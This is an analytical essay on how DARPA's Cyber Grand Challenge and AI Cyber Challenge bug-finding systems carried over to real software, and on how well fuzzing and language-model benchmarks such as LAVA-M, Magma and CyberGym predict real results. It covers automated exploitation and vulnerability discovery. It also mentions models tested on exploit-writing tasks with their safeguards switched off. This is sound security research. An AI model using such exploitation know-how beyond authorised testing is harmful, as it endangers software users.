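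ForAllSecure also left out much of what it had built for the contest. During a year of development funded by DARPA, the team had spent a good deal of time on automatic patches that slowed a program by no more than 5 percent and on an expert system that decided when to install them. When the company began selling to defence users, they steered it towards finding flaws. It postponed automatic patching because lawyers thought that changing a vendor's program might breach the licence or end the customer's right to support. Yet Brumley had told CyberScoop in 2017 that the Pentagon was largely interested in Mayhem's ability to repair software, and the first contract covered custom patching. In early 2019, he wrote in IEEE Spectrum that the service mostly pointed out problems for human experts to fix.

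The range of software Mayhem supported also grew slowly. CyberScoop reported in 2017 that it ran on Linux and would soon run on Windows. The later announcement still lists only compiled languages on Linux, with other operating systems as a long-term goal. Java needed further work because a flaw in a Java program requires a different kind of proof.

The contest probably did cause the sale. Brumley wrote that customers had doubted whether the technology was practical and that the company needed a way to prove itself. In his view, the final was the first time the Defense Department had seen a machine act on its own in cybersecurity. He had a commercial interest in this account, but the timing supports it, and a buyer who couldn't test such a tool could use a public win over six other systems as evidence. DARPA's scoring helped ForAllSecure find customers for an ability that the Debian work had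 already shown.

### Mechanical Phish and Xandra

Mechanical Phish's makers compared the CGC systems with the cars in DARPA's first self-driving contest, which took place in a desert. They wrote that the systems "would suffer" on truly real-world software as much as those cars would in a city. One of the biggest engineering problems they named was modelling the operating system, which they had mostly avoided on DECREE.

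Shellphish published the whole system, but its documentation, *mecha docs*, warns that it was not designed to be "turn-key" and might not install without extreme effort. About a dozen people had built the system in just over three months, and it contained roughly 100,000 lines of code. The part that lasted was angr, the Santa Barbara researchers' binary analysis toolkit, which made up around 70,000 of those lines.

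According to Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, preparing for the contest made angr far faster and more reliable, and laboratories and companies around the world have since used it. They built angr themselves, but anyone can inspect and run its code, which was not possible with the CGC version of Mayhem. Angr is a tool for researchers, and an analyst using it on ordinary software still chooses the target and interprets the results, which Mechanical Phish did without human help in the final.

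Ramblr, the team's tool for rewriting compiled programs, carried over less well. It turns a program back into assembly language, a readable form of machine code, inserts the repair and builds the program again. To do this, it has to judge which numbers in the file are addresses, because only those should change when code moves. DECREE programs made that easier because they were small, contained all their own library code and had mostly been compiled without optimisation. The team later used Ramblr on programs from other hacking contests, but advised against using it on large real-world software, where wrong guesses are more likely and the tool can't rule them out.

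Some of the patching work was of no use outside a contest. Mechanical Phish added instructions to its patched programs that froze a common emulator, so that rivals could not study them. It also hid a back door in the programs in case another team copied one.

The finalists' ranking is also a poor guide to their lasting value. Mechanical Phish finished third even though it exploited 15 programs, four more than the next best system. Teams lost one round of defence points for each patch they installed, and a few hours before the start, the Mechanical Phish team decided to install every patch as soon as it was ready. In the team's later simulations, the system would have finished first if it had patched only the programs it could exploit itself. Its third place therefore partly reflects a choice about a penalty that ordinary software does not have.

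There is much less evidence for Xandra, the runner-up. GrammaTech's *The Cyber Grand Challenge*, by one of Xandra's builders, covers the contest and gives no example of the system finding a flaw in ordinary software. Xandra combined AFL with GrammaTech's symbolic execution engine, Grace. Xandra's builders thought its most unusual feature was its use of the normal traffic that DARPA supplied, which could include thousands of recordings per program. A modified copy of AFL replayed each recording and kept only those that reached new code.

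Many recordings failed when replayed because the server had given the original client a random code and required the client to send it back. In a new run the server generated a different code and rejected the old one. Xandra searched for text that appeared in both the recorded input and the recorded reply but was missing from the new reply. It treated this text as the old code and tried replacing it with pieces of the new reply until the program ran further.

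Websites use similar codes to keep users logged in, so the technique could be useful elsewhere. But it needs recordings of real use, and GrammaTech acknowledged that companies whose software runs on customers' own computers would have fewer of them. Grace was an in-house tool, and in its account GrammaTech does not report changing it for Linux. Without a later result on a named program, a sceptic has no reason to count Xandra as a case of transfer.

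### Bringing ordinary software to DECREE

The clearest record of what a CGC system needed before it could examine ordinary software comes from Trail of Bits. The company's own entry did not reach the final, but its system, Cyberdyne, did the bug-finding for one of the finalists, Deep Red. Trail of Bits then wanted to examine Linux programs and decided that moving them to DECREE would be quicker than moving Cyberdyne to Linux (Goodman and Dinaburg, 2018, *The Past, Present, and Future of Cyberdyne*).

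Engineers first wrote a version of the standard C library that used only DECREE's system calls. When a program needed a feature DECREE lacked, such as creating a new thread, the library usually reported either success or that the feature did not exist. A few functions, including those for opening a file and reading the time, needed more care. The clock, for example, had to show a plausible date and never run backwards. The engineers then compiled the program and its dependencies into one file, removed the unused code, and avoided processor instructions that were hard for the symbolic executor to handle.

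Using Cyberdyne on real software required the program's source code, which the system had not needed in the Cyber Grand Challenge. This approach also could not handle programs that depend on graphics or shared memory. It suited software that takes in data and processes it, such as image decoders and compression libraries, which already resemble the contest's challenge binaries.

In August 2016, Cyberdyne audited zlib, a widely used compression library, for Mozilla's Secure Open Source fund. Trail of Bits' *Automated Code Audit’s First Customer* (2016) called it, to the company's knowledge, the first paid security audit by a cyber reasoning system. The company said that Cyberdyne had covered much more code than a human could, faster, in more detail and for less money.

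Cyberdyne found no memory errors in zlib. Goodman and Dinaburg had expected this because the library was so well studied, and they concluded that the code they had assessed was highly unlikely to contain any. Their coverage figures are a reason for more caution. Cyberdyne ran over 93 percent of the lines in the two files where earlier vulnerabilities had occurred, but only 44 percent of the lines in `deflate.c`, which does much of the compression, and none of `infback.c`, which zlib's own tests cover completely. Finding no errors also doesn't show whether the tool would have caught one if it had been there.

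TrustInSoft's *Auditing zlib* (2016) reports that the joint audit found subtle issues, which zlib's co-author Mark Adler fixed. According to Goodman and Dinaburg, TrustInSoft's analyser found these issues, which involved code whose effect the C language leaves undefined, so different compilers may treat it differently. The confirmed findings are therefore not evidence for the CGC system.

People also did much of the work around the automated search, adjusting the build and writing the harnesses, which Trail of Bits called drivers. The CGC contestants had not needed to do either job on DECREE. `infback.c` went untested because no driver called it. Ten years later, Trail of Bits reported that a language model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, had set up a fuzzing campaign for zlib in a day, where skilled researchers had once needed weeks. That is also a company's claim, but the tool that took over the manual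 work did not come from the CGC.

### Fuzzing combined with symbolic execution

Several finalists arrived at much the same method, which was arguably more useful outside the contest than most of their code. Mechanical Phish used a tool called Driller, which runs a fuzzer, then traces each input the fuzzer has kept and solves for changes that would reach new parts of the program. Cyberdyne added a component that spliced inputs together. For example, combining an input that solved a maze with one that contained an overlong name might reach a flaw on the high-score screen after the maze.

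A Google engineer wrote AFL outside the contest, and the teams at Carnegie Mellon and Trail of Bits had built symbolic executors before it began. Brumley gave conflicting accounts of whether the contest brought fuzzing and symbolic execution together. In IEEE Spectrum, he described the combination as part of the Mayhem that his team started building in 2010. In his 2018 article, he wrote that researchers had favoured symbolic execution as academically promising and discovered during the contest that a portfolio of techniques worked better. In 2013, Edge described Mayhem as mixing symbolic execution with normal runs of the program and did not mention fuzzing, which supports the later date.

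Similarly, Shellphish built the first version of what became Driller in the two and a half weeks before the qualifier. The contest thus seems to have pushed at least two groups towards combining fuzzing with symbolic execution. Others might have combined them anyway, since both techniques were available and each makes up for weaknesses in the other. There is no comparable field without a contest to check against.

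It is less clear how much of the combination of fuzzing and symbolic execution lasted. Symbolic execution was unusually easy on DECREE. Trail of Bits' AIxCC system still used fuzzers, but relied mainly on them and language models, which supplied many of the inputs that a solver might once have worked out.

### The people who competed twice

Some CGC entrants, including Shellphish and Trail of Bits, later reached the final of AIxCC. Trail of Bits' *2025 Year in Review* (2025) records that the company made its AIxCC system, Buttercup, open source when the contest ended.

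This kind of transfer is the easiest to document but the hardest to credit to the CGC, because Shellphish was already an established hacking team attached to a research laboratory and Trail of Bits already had a symbolic executor. The contest clearly gave Shellphish practice in building dependable software. Its members were used to writing prototypes that worked just well enough for a paper, and during the CGC they began testing each change automatically and tracking bugs systematically. They could rarely test the whole system against DARPA's real contest software, because each session came unannounced and lasted about 30 minutes on average, enough for five rounds.

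Trail of Bits had been through the CGC as well, yet its AIxCC system nearly stopped scoring partway through the final.

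## Do results on artificial flaws predict results on real ones?

The CGC teams' later work is weak evidence about whether results on artificial flaws predict results on real ones, because the system, the targets and the people all changed at once. Research on fuzzers comes closer to a controlled experiment. Researchers can run several tools on programs with artificial flaws and on programs with real ones, using the same computers and the same amount of time, and see whether the same tools do best on both.

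### The CGC programs as a shared test set

In 2016, shortly before the CGC final, Trail of Bits ported DARPA's already published challenge programs from DECREE to Linux, macOS and Windows, where most analysis tools work. Its engineers replaced DECREE's seven system calls with their nearest equivalents on each system and made small fixes for different compilers.

Trail of Bits' *Your tool works better than mine?* argued that the CGC programs might be the most useful product of the contest, mainly because a real application has no complete list of flaws. If a tool finds 12 flaws in a web browser, nobody knows whether it missed three or three hundred. The company had "very high confidence" that people had found every flaw in the CGC programs, so a researcher could also count the flaws a tool missed.

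That confidence was probably a little too high. In the final a few days later, competitors found unintended flaws in at least 5 of the 20 programs they broke. The final used different programs, but they were written under similar rules.

Researchers adopted the programs, but rarely the same ones. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) reported that, of the 296 programs in the collection, tests of Driller used 126, while tests of the fuzzers VUzzer and Steelix used 63 and 17. *Adaptive Grey-Box Fuzz-Testing with Thompson Sampling* (2018) used 75. Some omissions are justified, since many fuzzers can't handle a challenge built from several communicating programs. But a score on 17 programs is not comparable with a score on 126, so much of the benefit of a shared set was lost.

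The programs are also small. Klees and colleagues reported that the qualifier programs averaged 1,774 lines and that many used simple text-based protocols. *A Feature-Oriented Corpus for Understanding, Evaluating and Improving Fuzz Testing* (2019) objected that nobody had measured which features of the programs make their flaws hard to find. A fuzzer's failure to find a flaw therefore does not point to a particular weakness in the fuzzer.

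### Injected flaws, restored flaws and coverage

Researchers have built three main alternatives. One is LAVA, a tool from 2016 that inserts flaws into existing C programs automatically:

1. It runs the program on a normal input and traces where each byte goes.
2. It looks for bytes that the program has read but hardly uses, such as an ignored field in a file header.
3. It adds code that saves four of those bytes.
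4. At a later point in the same run, it adds a check that corrupts memory if the four bytes equal a particular constant.
5. It confirms that the right input causes a crash and that normal inputs do not.

LAVA's creators used it to make LAVA-M, a set of four small Linux utilities with 2,265 flaws, most of them in one program. Every flaw follows the same pattern, so a fuzzer can do well on LAVA-M while being good at little else. Guessing all four bytes of a flaw's trigger at once is nearly hopeless, but a fuzzer that can check each byte separately needs at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 tries. A fuzzer can also extract all the constants from the compiled program into a list, called a dictionary, and paste them into its inputs.

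*Magma* (Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer, 2020), by contrast, uses real flaws. Its builders take a past bug report and undo the repair in a current version of the program. Suppose the developers of the server with the 64-byte name block had fixed its flaw by rejecting longer names. Magma's builders would remove that check and add a small monitor just before the copying code. The monitor records that a fuzzer has *reached* the flaw when any name arrives there, and *triggered* it when the name is longer than 64 bytes. If the fuzzer also registers a failure, it has *detected* the flaw. The builders restored 118 flaws in seven programs this way, analysing each report by hand.

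The restored flaws need maintenance. In *The Impact of Magma*, Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues (2026) found that 57 of the 138 flaws in an expanded version no longer fitted the current code. They repaired most of them and gave up on 11. In a 24-hour test of the updated set, the fuzzer AFL++ triggered 40 of the 127 flaws, Honggfuzz 28 and libFuzzer 10. Together the three reached 77 flaws but triggered only 43. In the other 34 cases, they ran the flawed code without meeting the condition that causes the fault.

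Google's FuzzBench measures coverage, the amount of a real program's code that a fuzzer runs, instead of counting flaws. Coverage gives a usable number even when nothing crashes, and nobody has to find or plant flaws first. The 34 cases in Magma show the drawback, which is that running the flawed code counts as success whether or not the fault occurs.

Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing*, reviewed 150 fuzzing papers from 2018 to 2023 and counted how many used each set:

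| Test set | Programs | Flaws | Papers using it, of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CGC qualifier programs | 131, artificial | 590, artificial | 8 (any CGC programs) |
| LAVA-M | 4, real | 2,265, artificial | 26 |
| Magma, first version | 7, real | 118, real | 6 |
| FuzzBench | 21, real | Not counted | 15 |

The program and flaw counts come from the 2020 Magma paper. Another 91 of the 150 papers used no shared test set. Schloegel and colleagues describe LAVA-M as flawed and the CGC programs as widely considered outdated. But the CGC programs are more varied than LAVA-M's. In a statistical comparison by Magma's builders, the four LAVA-M programs clustered tightly, while the CGC programs spread widely, as Magma's did.

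### The same fuzzers on artificial and real flaws

Bundt, Fasano and colleagues ran the most direct comparison in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022). Three of the five researchers had helped create LAVA, so they had no obvious reason to want it to do badly. They tested eight fuzzers on the four LAVA-M programs and on 16 from Rode0day, a recurring bug-finding competition whose organisers mostly used newer versions of LAVA. Runs lasted one to 28 days and used 733,000 processor-hours in total.

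Tests on the artificial flaws ranked the tools fairly clearly. QSYM, which combines fuzzing with symbolic execution, was best at finding flaws in 10 of the 16 Rode0day programs. In a group of one-day runs, AFL found 15 of 861 flaws without a dictionary and 655 with one.

Rode0day's organisers tried to make some flaws harder to find by requiring three values from the input to satisfy an equation, such as *xy* − *z* = *C*, where *C* is a constant. A fuzzer or solver can set *x* and *y* to zero, which reduces the equation to *z* = −*C*, a comparison with a single constant. Even in the harder group of Rode0day programs, the median flaw took only about three hours to find.

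Three of the Rode0day programs also contained at least 50 publicly reported real flaws. No fuzzer found any of them in any run, so the experiment can't show whether QSYM, which led on the artificial flaws, would also have led on the real ones.

The setup partly explains that zero. Most of the real flaws needed a sanitizer to be detected, and the researchers had left it off because LAVA's flaws crash without one. All 17 of the real flaws they could check in the network tool tcpdump needed command-line options that the competition did not use, so no input could have reached them. DECREE programs had no command-line options, so a tool built for the CGC never had to choose any.

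The flaws' position in the code explains much of the rest. LAVA can insert a flaw only along a path that a known input already takes. In the three programs with real flaws, 172 of the 204 artificial ones lay at most one branch away from code that fuzzers usually reached within an hour. In the file-type identifier `file`, the two real flaws that could be detected without a sanitizer lay behind at least two further functions. In SQLite, inputs that trigger the known flaws run 10,454 blocks of code, about a third of which never ran in any experiment.

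This comparison also has a selection effect. Google's OSS-Fuzz had been testing `file` for years, so the easy real flaws were probably gone, which partly explains why the remaining ones were hard to find. A recent programming mistake might be as easy to find as an injected one. In a later FuzzBench experiment, improved versions of AFL++ and Honggfuzz occasionally found three of the four known flaws in `file`.

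### How stable a ranking is on one kind of flaw

A ranking of bug-finding tools can't carry over from artificial flaws to real ones unless it also holds on a second sample of the same kind. Klees and colleagues examined 32 fuzzing papers and found problems in every evaluation. They then used more than 50,000 processor-hours to rerun a comparison of AFL and AFLFast, a modified version that tests rarely used paths more heavily. AFLFast generally found more crashes on three tools for handling compiled programs, but the difference was not statistically significant on two image and video programs. All five programs were real, so the choice of program can change the result even without artificial flaws.

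Chance also affects the results, because fuzzers work at random. On one of the programs, a single AFL run found about 1,200 crashing inputs and a single AFLFast run found about 800. Over 30 runs each, the medians were about 400 for AFL and 1,250 for AFLFast. Crash counts are also a poor measure of how many flaws a program has. On another program, the fuzzers' own sorting method reported more than 57,000 distinct crashes, but nine repairs fixed them.

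Paaßen, Surminski and colleagues (2021), in *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!*, did a similar study on 42 CGC programs that Trail of Bits had ported to Linux. They kept only programs with one known flaw that gave an attacker control, because flaws that leak data need not cause a crash. They counted a crash only if it occurred in the original program and not in the repaired version. They ran eight fuzzers or fuzzer settings, normally 30 times each for up to 24 hours, using more than 280,000 processor-hours in total.

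They then drew 1,000 random subsets of each of several sizes and recalculated the ranking for each subset. With 15 programs, some subsets reversed the order of two leading settings. Even with 35 of the 42 programs, some subsets changed the order substantially. A researcher who tested on 17 CGC programs could therefore have found a different winner by choosing a different 17.

Both studies tested AFL and AFLFast. The two fuzzers performed about equally on the CGC programs after 30 runs. Klees and colleagues found the same on the image and video programs but not on the other three. This comparison is a weak test because the studies used different versions of both fuzzers and measured different things. It suggests that whether CGC results match results on real programs depends on which real programs one picks.

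### New bugs in real software as a yardstick

Counting previously unknown bugs in real software avoids artificial flaws, but someone has to decide which reports are valid. Researchers often count CVEs, the public identifiers for reported vulnerabilities. Schloegel and colleagues checked 339 CVEs claimed in 35 fuzzing papers. Maintainers had fixed or acknowledged only 43 percent and had ignored 20 percent. Another 11 percent were invalid, and the rest were still reserved, with no public details.

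One fuzzer in the review, MemLock, was credited with 26 CVEs, but six of them referred to a single bug that the maintainers never acknowledged. MemLock had also been reported to find far more "unique" crashes than AFL on three programs. When Schloegel and colleagues traced those crashes to their causes, they attributed three bugs to MemLock and four to AFL. Counting "unique" crashes had ranked the fuzzers wrongly even though the programs were real.

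### When the ranking is likely to hold

None of these studies produced a usable ranking of the same tools on both artificial and real flaws, so any rule about when rankings on one predict rankings on the other is partly inference.

Tools probably rank in the same order on artificial and real flaws when the gap between them is large and comes from an obstacle that real software also has. On the CGC programs used to test Driller, the fuzzer AFL found 68 flaws in 24 hours and angr's symbolic executor found 16, according to Klees and colleagues. Large companies also came to rely mainly on fuzzing to test their own software. QSYM's lead in Bundt and colleagues' study is another plausible case, because QSYM also reached the most code on about half of the Rode0day programs. Its advantage was therefore not confined to LAVA's kind of check.

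A ranking of tools on artificial flaws is unlikely to hold for real ones when the artificial flaws all share a pattern that a tool can exploit. A dictionary made AFL look more than 40 times better on injected flaws, but there is no evidence of a similar gain on flaws that don't depend on a single constant. The ranking can also fail to hold when the test setup settles choices that the tool or its user would normally make, such as which sanitizer or command-line options to use. When two tools are close, a small set of programs can't rank them reliably, whether the flaws are real or artificial.

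By this reasoning, the CGC programs are better than LAVA-M for comparing how well tools search, because several groups wrote varied flaws into them by hand. The CGC programs are still a poor guide to which tool works best on a project with several hundred thousand lines of code.

### Language models and past vulnerabilities

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a much larger test set for systems based on language models, with 1,507 real vulnerabilities from 188 projects, all found by OSS-Fuzz and later repaired. The median project has about 387,000 lines, more than 200 times as many as the average CGC qualifier program. In the main task, a system gets the code from just before the repair and a short description of the flaw, and has to write an input that triggers it.

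The referee automatically runs the input on the versions before and after the repair, with sanitizers on, and accepts the input if only the older version crashes. This uses the maintainers' repair to test whether the system found the right flaw. To separate each repair from unrelated changes, the researchers searched the project's changes from the relevant day for the first one that stopped the crash.

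In 18 cases, the systems' inputs showed that the maintainers' repair was incomplete, so the researchers replaced the "after" version with a later one. Because the method relies on OSS-Fuzz, it covers mainly memory errors in C and C++ that fuzzers had already found through existing harnesses, and it can't measure how well a system finds other kinds of flaw.

Without extended reasoning, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4, solved 17.9 percent of the tasks. On a random sample of 300 tasks, GPT-5 solved 7.7 percent with minimal reasoning and 22.0 percent with high reasoning. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to current ones. Three models tuned for SWE-bench, a test of ordinary software repair, solved 2 percent or less, so their strength on one set of real tasks did not carry over to another.

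The researchers also checked whether CyberGym scores predicted success at finding new flaws. They ran GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on the latest versions of 431 projects without describing any flaw to the models. GPT-4.1 found 7 zero-days and GPT-5, with high reasoning, found 22. Both models found 4 of the same ones. GPT-5 had also done better on CyberGym, where GPT-4.1 solved about 9 percent of the tasks.

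Wang and colleagues compared two models, which is too few to support their conclusion that CyberGym is a reliable proxy for real-world ability. Two models would rank in the same order on both tests by chance half the time. The order also depends on the settings, since GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored below GPT-4.1 on the benchmark. The result is encouraging mainly because the gap between the models was large in both tests.

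The AIxCC fuzzing baseline found 34 of the 63 planted flaws within six hours. In OSS-Fuzz, by contrast, fuzzers take a median of 324 days to reveal a vulnerability, according to a figure cited by Wang and colleagues. The two results were measured differently, because the baseline had the right harness and 16 processor cores for each test. Even so, the difference is large enough to suggest that many of the planted flaws were easier to trigger than typical real ones.

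### Answers the models may have seen

Unlike an ordinary fuzzer, a language model may have seen reports and fixes for past vulnerabilities in training, as Trail of Bits warned about AIxCC's sample problem. Remembering the fix gives a model an advantage, and CyberGym gives an idea of how much. GPT-4.1's success rate rose greatly when the researchers gave it the fix and a record of the crash along with the description of the vulnerability.

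To test for this contamination, Wang and colleagues compared each model's results on vulnerabilities disclosed before and after its knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends:

| Model | Before cutoff | After cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% of 1,419 | 12.5% of 88 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% of 1,365 | 5.6% of 142 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% of 1,394 | 8.0% of 113 |
| o4-mini | 2.4% of 1,365 | 2.8% of 142 |

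None of the differences was statistically significant, and three of the four models did slightly better on the newer flaws. This is reasonable evidence against a large effect of memory in those three models. The evidence is weaker for GPT-4.1, which solved only 8 of the 142 newer tasks. If its true success rate were four percentage points lower on unseen flaws, a sample of that size would fail to show the difference more often than not. Newer flaws may also be easier or harder than older ones, which could hide or imitate an effect of memory.

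The newest vulnerability in this version of CyberGym dates from April 2025. The comparison is impossible for any model with a later training cutoff, because every task predates that cutoff. Contamination could also grow as people publish discussions of the benchmark and solutions to it.

Later test sets cover more of the work but still draw on past vulnerabilities. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) uses 920 vulnerabilities from 139 projects and, like AIxCC, requires systems to find, prove and repair a flaw. Its tasks are generated automatically from public vulnerability data, which should make it easier to add recent ones. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) starts with an input that already triggers a flaw and requires the system to turn it into a working attack, which is closer to what the CGC final required. Its 898 tasks include some from the Linux kernel,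 which AIxCC's organisers had dropped, and from V8, Google's JavaScript engine. Wang, Schiller and colleagues report that the leading models, with their safeguards switched off, succeeded on a "non-trivial fraction" of the tasks.

AIxCC's organisers avoided contamination by writing new flaws. Researchers who use real flaws can avoid it only by testing models on them soon after disclosure, before the next generation of models trains on them. CyberGym includes only vulnerabilities that maintainers had fixed at least three months earlier, to give users time to update, so even a new task has been public for months before a model is tested on it.

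## What carried over from the AI Cyber Challenge

AIxCC's finalists worked on real projects, so their systems could find accidental flaws as well as planted ones. The contest itself therefore produced some evidence about ordinary software, and several teams have since added more by running their systems on other projects.

### Three counts of the real flaws

Published counts of the real flaws from the final vary between 18 and 27. DARPA reported 18 when it announced the winners, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 in the organisers' database. Woeste gives 27 in *Hack to the Future*. She works for the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), which coordinated the reports to maintainers.

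| Count | What it covers | C and Java | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 (DARPA) | Real flaws the organisers had identified by 8 August 2025 | 6 and 12 | 11 patches |
| 25 (Zhang and colleagues) | Distinct real flaws in the contest's records, from 10 projects | 10 and 15 | 12 flaws patched |
| 27 (Woeste) | Candidate issues that engineers reproduced for disclosure | Not stated | Not stated |

Neither DARPA nor Zhang and colleagues explain the gap between 18 and 25. Deciding which crashes come from the same flaw takes judgement, and DARPA published its count only six weeks after the scored round began, so later analysis may have confirmed more flaws. Four of the ten C flaws that Zhang and colleagues list are signed integer overflows, in which a result is too large for the variable that holds it. Leaving these out would give six, which matches DARPA's count of C flaws, but that may be a coincidence.

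Woeste does not list the 27 issues, so nobody can match them one by one with the 25. Adding up the teams' own totals would not help, because different systems found the same flaws. FuzzingBrain, which came fourth, found six zero-days, four of which other teams also found. According to Zhang and colleagues, a small number of the 63 planted flaws were themselves real zero-days that the organisers had come across while preparing the challenges or had taken from unreported OSS-Fuzz findings.

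Many of the real flaws look fairly mild. Of the 15 in Java, eight are stack overflows and six exhaust the program's memory. A Java stack overflow usually means the program has nested function calls too deeply. It can stop the program, but it can't give an attacker control the way a C buffer overflow can. The C flaws are more varied and include three different crashes in curl and a stack buffer overflow in Wireshark, the same type of mistake as the 64-byte name block.

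PDFBox accounts for nine of the 25. The three health-care projects without planted flaws yielded one real flaw between them, a stack overflow in healthcare-data-harmonization.

The systems patched 12 of the 25 real flaws (48 percent), compared with 43 of the 54 planted flaws they found (80 percent). Planted flaws modelled on past vulnerabilities may be easier to repair because the usual fix is well known. A parser that runs out of stack space may instead need a new limit on how deeply a document can nest, which someone has to choose. This explanation is untested, and the sample of real flaws is small.

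### What happened when the reports reached maintainers

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which is part of the Linux Foundation and had advised the contest, brought in OSTIF to handle the real flaws. OSTIF chose Ada Logics, a company experienced in fuzzing open-source software, to check each finding before any maintainer heard about it. Its engineers reproduced the crashes over several rounds of testing, with help from the teams and Kudu Dynamics. Several of the reports to maintainers included a patch that one of the systems had written.

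Some projects had already fixed the problem. Woeste thinks this probably happened because AIxCC teams had given the projects the contest's harnesses before Ada Logics finished checking, and fuzzing with those harnesses found the same bugs again. If so, ordinary fuzzing could find those flaws once a suitable harness existed, which makes them weaker evidence of what the competing systems added. DARPA had also noted one C flaw that maintainers discovered and patched during the contest.

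OSS-Fuzz had already found another of the issues, but the project had not yet fixed it. Strictly speaking, this was not a zero-day.

Other findings were not security problems by a project's own standards. Apache POI, which reads Microsoft Office files, warns developers to "Expect any type of Exception when processing documents", so applications that use it should be ready to catch them. Woeste reports that findings based on exceptions were therefore non-issues. Zhang and colleagues list four real flaws in POI, three that exhaust memory and one stack overflow, and POI's policy may well cover all of them.

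The policy makes sense for a library, because its maintainers do not control the programs that use it. A website that converts uploaded documents could still crash if its developers ignored the warning. Whether such a crash is a vulnerability therefore depends on the application, and the contest's referee only had the library. The organisers planted a flaw in POI that makes it allocate too much memory, so a system could earn points for a type of finding that POI's maintainers might have rejected.

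Woeste does not say how many of the 27 issues the maintainers accepted. The six affected projects she names (curl, shadowsocks, healthcare-data-harmonization, HertzBeat, Little CMS and mongoose) account for only 10 of the 25 flaws that Zhang and colleagues list. The others are in PDFBox, POI, systemd and Wireshark. Woeste may have named only the projects whose maintainers still had something to fix, in which case fewer than half of the real flaws needed action. This is a guess, but it is a reason not to treat 18, 25 or 27 as the number of vulnerabilities that the contest removed from real software.

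She suggests that the systems read a project's documentation and check whether its maintainers would accept a finding before reporting it. AIxCC did not test this skill because every reproducible crash in a project's own code could count.

### Flaws found after the contest

Three finalist teams have since reported many more flaws than were found in the final. The figures come from Woeste, and each percentage is a share of the flaws that team reported.

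| Team | Flaws | Where | Confirmed by maintainers | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing Brain | 62 | 26 projects, including the CUPS printing system and OpenLDAP | 43 (69%) | 36 (58%) |
| Team Atlanta | 25 | 16 projects, including PHP and memcached | 17 (68%) | 9 (36%) |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 22 | 12 in the Linux kernel and related components, 10 in other software | Not stated | Not stated |

Confirmation by maintainers is better evidence than a crash count, and a confirmation rate of about two-thirds is respectable. In the fuzzing papers that Schloegel and colleagues reviewed, maintainers had fixed or acknowledged 43 percent of the claimed CVEs. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because some reports from the AIxCC teams may still be waiting for an answer. Woeste's article appeared on the website of OpenSSF, which hosts two of the resulting tools and has an interest in their success.

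Team Atlanta's bug total grew quickly. In March 2026, Chin and colleagues reported that the team's winning system had found 10 bugs in 8 projects. By then, maintainers had fixed three and confirmed one. Each run in OSS-CRS, the researchers' framework for ordinary machines, had 16 processor cores, up to 24 hours and a $50 budget for language models.

The system's symbolic-execution component was left out because it was incompatible with many projects and had contributed only 1.7 percent of the system's results in the AI Cyber Challenge. Symbolic execution had been one of the main methods in the Cyber Grand Challenge.

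The Fuzzing Brain team rebuilt its system after the contest. Zhang and colleagues describe the original as a simple design with 23 separate strategies, each a short script that relied on a language model. Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FuzzingBrain V2*, describe a successor in which several agents, programs that use a language model to choose and carry out steps, divide the work:

1. A conventional analysis tool maps which functions each harness can reach.
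2. The system assigns a separate worker to each combination of harness and sanitizer.
3. One agent divides the reachable code into features, such as reading one section of an image file.
4. A second agent examines the functions one at a time and describes each suspicious place by its position in the program's logic, because models often invent line numbers.
5. A third checks whether the suspicion is plausible, and a fourth tries to write an input that causes a crash, with fuzzers running alongside.

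The system counts a flaw only if an input reliably makes a sanitizer report a crash. This test is close to AIxCC's own and ensures that maintainers get a crash they can reproduce, but both tests miss flaws that cause no crash.

The new version found 36 of the 40 planted C flaws from the AIxCC final. This is a weak test of progress because the developers had already competed on those challenges and could use later models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. On real projects, the paper's abstract reports 29 zero-days in 12 projects, all confirmed and fixed, but its introduction reports 41 in 19 projects. Woeste's figures are higher than both, and more useful because they separate confirmed flaws from unconfirmed ones.

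The kernel findings by 42-b3yond-6ug are a different kind of transfer because the final had no Linux kernel tasks. The team's kernel work goes back to the semifinal, and Woeste writes that the team has since expanded its system. Without confirmation rates, it is unclear how many of the 12 flaws the kernel's maintainers consider real problems.

### From contest entries to shared tools

Kathleen Fisher, director of the DARPA office responsible for information technology, said in the podcast episode *AIxCC* (DARPA, 2025) that teams had to publish their code to collect their prize money. All seven systems were public by September 2025. DARPA and ARPA-H had also set aside $1.4 million for teams that put their technology into software used in critical infrastructure, and each finalist could earn up to $200,000 of it in steps of $10,000. Woeste's account of the contest's legacy does not mention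 any payments, so it cannot be used to judge how much integration the prizes led to.

*From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) announced that OpenSSF had accepted OSS-CRS in April 2026. It joined as a sandbox project, which brings mentoring, regular meetings and publicity (Georgia Tech, 2026). FuzzingBrain is now an OpenSSF project too, and the foundation has accepted a third tool, which had not finished moving when Woeste wrote. A special interest group oversees the work.

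By 20 April, developers had connected the bug-finding parts of all the finalists' systems to OSS-CRS, according to OpenSSF's *Meeting Notes* (2026). Work on running it remotely had stopped because they were waiting for a cloud account from Georgia Tech. In May, OpenSSF recorded a new triage mode, which groups similar crashes and writes a report on them before another system attempts a repair. The developers had also submitted a paper on CRSBench, a set of tests built from AIxCC challenges and others that Team Atlanta wrote.

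At a July meeting, a member of the group who had hunted for bugs both with and without OSS-CRS said that it could not carry knowledge from one project to another, resume an interrupted search with its context intact, or choose its own targets. According to OpenSSF's notes from the meeting, security researchers tend to look for one type of bug across many projects. An agent can work the same way, by searching for code that resembles a known mistake and then trying to prove that the code is vulnerable.

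These gaps match the contest's format. AIxCC's server assigned the projects and set a deadline for each task, so no team needed a system that could choose its own targets. In everyday security work, choosing a promising target may matter as much as analysing it well.

### What stands in the way of everyday use

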